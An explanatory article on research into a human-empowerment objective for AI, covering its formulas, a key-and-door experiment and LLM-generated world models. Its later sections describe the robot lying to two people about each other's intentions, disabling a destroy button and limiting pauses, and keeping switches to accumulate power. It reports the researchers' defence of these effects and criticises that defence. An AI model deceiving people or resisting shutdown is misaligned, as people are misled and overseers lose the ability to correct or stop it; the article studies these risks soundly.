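Two sure outcomes give log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. With the coin-tossing buttons, the person can get any one of four drinks with probability 0.5, which gives log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits, although empowerment is the same for both machines.

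In the last two rows, the robot prefers a machine that always gives tea to one that chooses at random, though the person controls neither. An unwelcome consequence is that the robot may prefer to settle a question itself rather than leave it to chance, even when it has no idea what the person wants.

### Protecting a person's last choice

The second formula makes the robot averse to inequality. The robot tries to keep the sum inside the formula low. With the inequality parameter ξ at 1, a person with 0 bits of power adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds 0.5, and a person with 10 bits adds about 0.001, so very powerful people hardly affect it.

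| Each person's power (bits) | Cost with ξ = 1 | Cost with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0 and 10 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 1.500 | 0.750 |
| 0, 10 and 10 | 1.002 | 1.000 |

When ξ is 1 and there are two people, taking one person's last choice always raises the cost, however much the other gains, because the person left with 0 bits contributes as much to the cost as both people did before. With three people, taking one person's last choice lowers the cost from 1.5 to about 1 if the other two gain a great deal. The robot would do this whenever it left each of the other two with more than 2 bits, which is a choice between more than four things.

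*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives the general rule that a parameter value of ξ protects a person's last choice against the gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 others who each start with 1 bit. Protecting that choice against a million others requires ξ to be about 20. Each bit a person lacks then multiplies their contribution to the cost by about a million, so the robot would attend almost entirely to the least powerful person.

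The robot protects a person's options much less when that person has many. When ξ is 1, taking one option from a person who has a hundred is acceptable if another person who has a hundred gains two. If the other person has two hundred, that person must gain five.

The third formula extends the calculation over time, and the parameter η makes the robot prefer steady power to power that swings between high and low. The robot then maximises long-term power only softly, choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always choosing the best one. Heitzig and Potham expect the metric to miss some important aspects of power, and full maximisation might drive those aspects to very bad values.

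### Menus, confirmations and promises

Because the metric accounts for human mistakes, a robot that follows it should limit the number of options it offers. Suppose a person picks the option they want with a weight of e^β and each other option with a weight of 1, where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The best number of options is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or about six when β and ζ are both 2.

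| Options offered | Chance of picking the intended one | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Offering only six would probably be kinder to a confused person, but the robot would have to choose which six without knowing what the person wanted. Someone who wanted something else could no longer get it.

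For the same reason, the robot should sometimes ask for confirmation. In the papers' example, a person orders the robot to do A or B and makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when ordering and when confirming. If the robot obeys at once, it does the right thing 90% of the time. If it asks for confirmation once, it starts again when the two answers differ, so it acts on a wrong order only if the person errs twice. With a discount of 1% per step, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 without confirmation, 0.96 with one and slightly less with two. The robot therefore asks once, and the person states their wish twice before it acts. In the 2025 paper, the robot asked twice and the person stated their wish three times, because that version didn't discount the steps in the first round.

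By the same formula, the robot obeys at once when the error rate is 1% and asks for confirmation twice when it is 30%. Near 50% it obeys at once again, because a confirmation then provides almost no information. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a high error rate led the robot to bypass the person, but the two robots had different choices, since the robot here had already committed to obeying a confirmed order.

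The metric also favours such commitments. Suppose the robot can do task A or task B, and the person wants one of them. The robot has three options:

- It does A without asking. One goal is certain and the other impossible, so the person has 0 bits.
- It offers two unlabelled buttons. The person can only guess, so each goal has an even chance, which gives log₂(2 × 0.25), or −1 bit.
- It promises that the first button means A and the second B. A person who presses the right button 90% of the time has log₂(2 × 0.81), or 0.70 bits.

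The promise works better because a person who knows how the robot will react can plan. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves more generally that, with a single, perfectly rational person, a robot that could bind itself to a complete policy at the start would never do worse by promising what it was going to do anyway. Real robots can't explain a whole policy, so they would have to choose a few promises that together cover many possible goals.

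The robot in this example can also substitute its own choice for the person's. If the person presses the right labelled button less than about 71% of the time, the promise is worth less than 0 bits, and the robot does better by picking a task itself. A person who is often confused would then no longer get to choose, and would get the wrong task half the time.

The robot can also be very protective. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. When the person has about a hundred attainable goals and the robot cares about the distant future, it hands over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step.

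A robot dividing resources between two people splits them equally if each person's power rises in proportion to their resources. It may give everything to one person if half the resources would be of little use. For example, if all the resources give a person 1 bit of power and half give a quarter of a bit, the robot's penalty is 1.68 for an equal split and 1.5 for giving everything to one person.

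### A key, a door and one person

Heitzig and Potham ran one learning experiment. In a small grid, a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal, a green square. Only the robot could pick up the key. The robot didn't know the person's goal and treated every open square as a possible one.

The program first learned how the person would behave for each possible goal, then trained the robot on the power that this behaviour gave the person. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Its moving away is encouraging, because some of the empowerment helpers described earlier stood in a corridor and blocked the person they were meant to help.

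However, the experiment had only one person, so the rules for dividing power between people had no effect. The robot couldn't influence what the person believed, and nobody could switch it off. The experiment shows that a program can learn from the metric in a very small world, but it doesn't test the promises, confirmations and menus, which the researchers derived on paper.

### When a false belief raises everyone's power

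Both papers predict that the robot may deceive people about each other. Heitzig and Potham work through an example with two people who can each insist or give way. If only one insists, that person always succeeds and the other succeeds a third of the time. If both give way, each succeeds three quarters of the time, and if both insist, each succeeds a sixth of the time.

Each person does better by insisting if they expect the other to give way, and by giving way if they expect the other to insist. The robot can't change these chances, but it can choose what each person believes. The table uses ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, and the cost is again the sum that the robot tries to keep low.

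| What the robot has them believe | What they do | Chances of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | One insists, one gives way | 100% and 33% | 10 |
| Each thinks the other will insist | Both give way | 75% and 75% | 3.6 |
| Each thinks the other will give way | Both insist | 17% and 17% | 72 |

The robot therefore makes each person falsely believe that the other will insist. This steering works only if they don't know about it. One person's chance of success rises from 33% to 75%, while the other's falls from 100% to 75% without that person knowing why.

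The robot can expect to gain from such lies when people who predict each other correctly still get a poor result. This happens in many ordinary conflicts, such as disputes over shared equipment or over who should back down in a negotiation.

An honest robot could achieve much of the same improvement. It could openly toss a coin to decide who gives way, an option the example doesn't include. Each person would then have a two-thirds chance, and the cost before the toss would be 4.5, which is far better than 10, though the lie still scores better.

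The lie could also fail in a second round, because each person has seen the other give way in the first. If both expect the same again, both insist, and the cost rises to 72. The example stops after one round, so it leaves out the loss of trust that would make a real mediator hesitate to lie.

### Buttons to pause or destroy the robot

The robot may also interfere with people's control over it. In the papers' model, it can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A working button adds to a person's power because it gives them one more outcome they can bring about. Pressing it removes the robot's help, either temporarily or permanently.

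Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calculates that the robot will usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button. It enables the pause button only if it expects the person to keep it paused for less than about one step in eleven. By the same formulas, it enables both buttons only if the chance of the person pressing the destroy button is below about one in a thousand per step.

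The more the person depends on the robot, the fewer pauses it tolerates. If the person could attain only 50 goals without it, the limit on pauses falls from about 9% of steps to about 1%. A very useful robot would therefore be harder to stop than a mediocre one, and it could become harder to stop over time if people lost skills or gave up other arrangements because they had its help.

To limit such dependence, the researchers suggest that the robot's designers could have it assume a small chance, at every step, of breaking down or turning against people. Plans that leave people helpless without the robot would then score worse. Assuming it might turn against people would also give the robot a reason to keep the destroy button working, but neither paper calculates how large that assumed chance would have to be.

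The robot may also gather power for itself without aiming to. In another example, it opens boxes that contain switches. Most of the switches have labels that only the robot can read. It hands over the switches that the person can use and keeps the rest, because handing over the rest would take time and add nothing to the person's power. It soon controls more of the world than the person does. It doesn't use the switches it keeps unless it needs them to open the next box.

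### The researchers' reply and a penalty on false beliefs

Heitzig and Potham say their reward could lead an AI to deceive people about each other and to refuse to be paused or destroyed. They argue that these effects are not clearly undesirable, because they occur only when they raise aggregate human power. In the example, the weaker of the two people gains a great deal from the lie, and some would accept a white lie from a human mediator with the same result.

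The reply is much less convincing for the pause button. People mostly want to pause a robot when they suspect it has misunderstood something. The robot then uses the same model they suspect to decide whether to allow the pause. If the model overstates how useful the robot is, it also overstates the harm of a pause. The researchers themselves warn that training could produce world models that are convenient but inaccurate, particularly about how people behave.

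One proposed remedy for deception is a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe others will do and what the robot predicts they will do. The robot would lose reward for lying about other people's intentions. It would also gain reward by telling people what it expects, which could correct mistaken beliefs it did not cause.

In the example, with η at 1, the penalty would need a weight of at least about 2.4 to cancel the robot's gain from lying. A person gives way once they think the other is more than 60% likely to insist, so the robot doesn't have to make them certain. Each person then gives the true outcome a probability of about 40%. By a standard measure of divergence, the gap between each person's belief and the truth is log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3 bits, which makes 2.6 bits in total. The penalty on those 2.6 bits has to offset the 6.4 that the lie adds to the robot's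 reward.

Even a heavy penalty would cover only beliefs about how other people will behave, so it would not have applied to the booking assistant that exaggerated bad weather to put users off a trip. The robot could also reduce the penalty by getting people to behave as others already expect. The penalty depends on the robot knowing what people believe, which is hard to observe.

### Whether a robot could have the model it needs

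Nobody has tested the penalty, or whether a trained robot would deceive people or disable its buttons. Both papers call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail, and for experiments in large environments with real people. A follow-up paper is meant to supply methods that work when the world is too large for an exact calculation.

All the calculations assume that the robot already has a good model of the world, with the right people, options and consequences in it. A language model might provide one by writing a small world model for each situation. Djaffal, Jamal, Heitzig and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn written descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, three times each.

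Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were consistent. Only 28 of those matched the researchers' reference model, even though the comparison ignored differences in naming and went only three steps ahead. The average score was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because two reasonable models can divide the same situation into different numbers of states.

Such differences can matter, however, for a robot that counts attainable goals. The most common error was to add structure that the reference didn't have. A machine that serves tea or coffee gives a person 1 bit. If the model lists three sizes of coffee that the machine doesn't offer, the same person appears to have 2 bits, and the robot may take away a real choice because it overestimates how many would remain. Three real sizes would also raise the figure to 2 bits, whether or not anyone cares about them.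 *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that the result depends on how finely the designer divides up goals. It suggests treating every state of the world model as a possible goal, but whoever writes the model still decides how many states there are.

The language models did worse on open-ended situations. Djaffal and colleagues wrote 14 of these, in which the right behaviour depends on local norms. In one, a company asks a robot at a venue in Riyadh for mixed seating at a dinner, and a staff member says privately that the venue prefers to separate men and women. For most of the language models, naming the country in such descriptions changed the structure of the world model, but automated scores for its meaning hardly changed. A robot could assign the same people different amounts of power depending on whether the description named the country, and the automated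 checks would probably not detect the difference.
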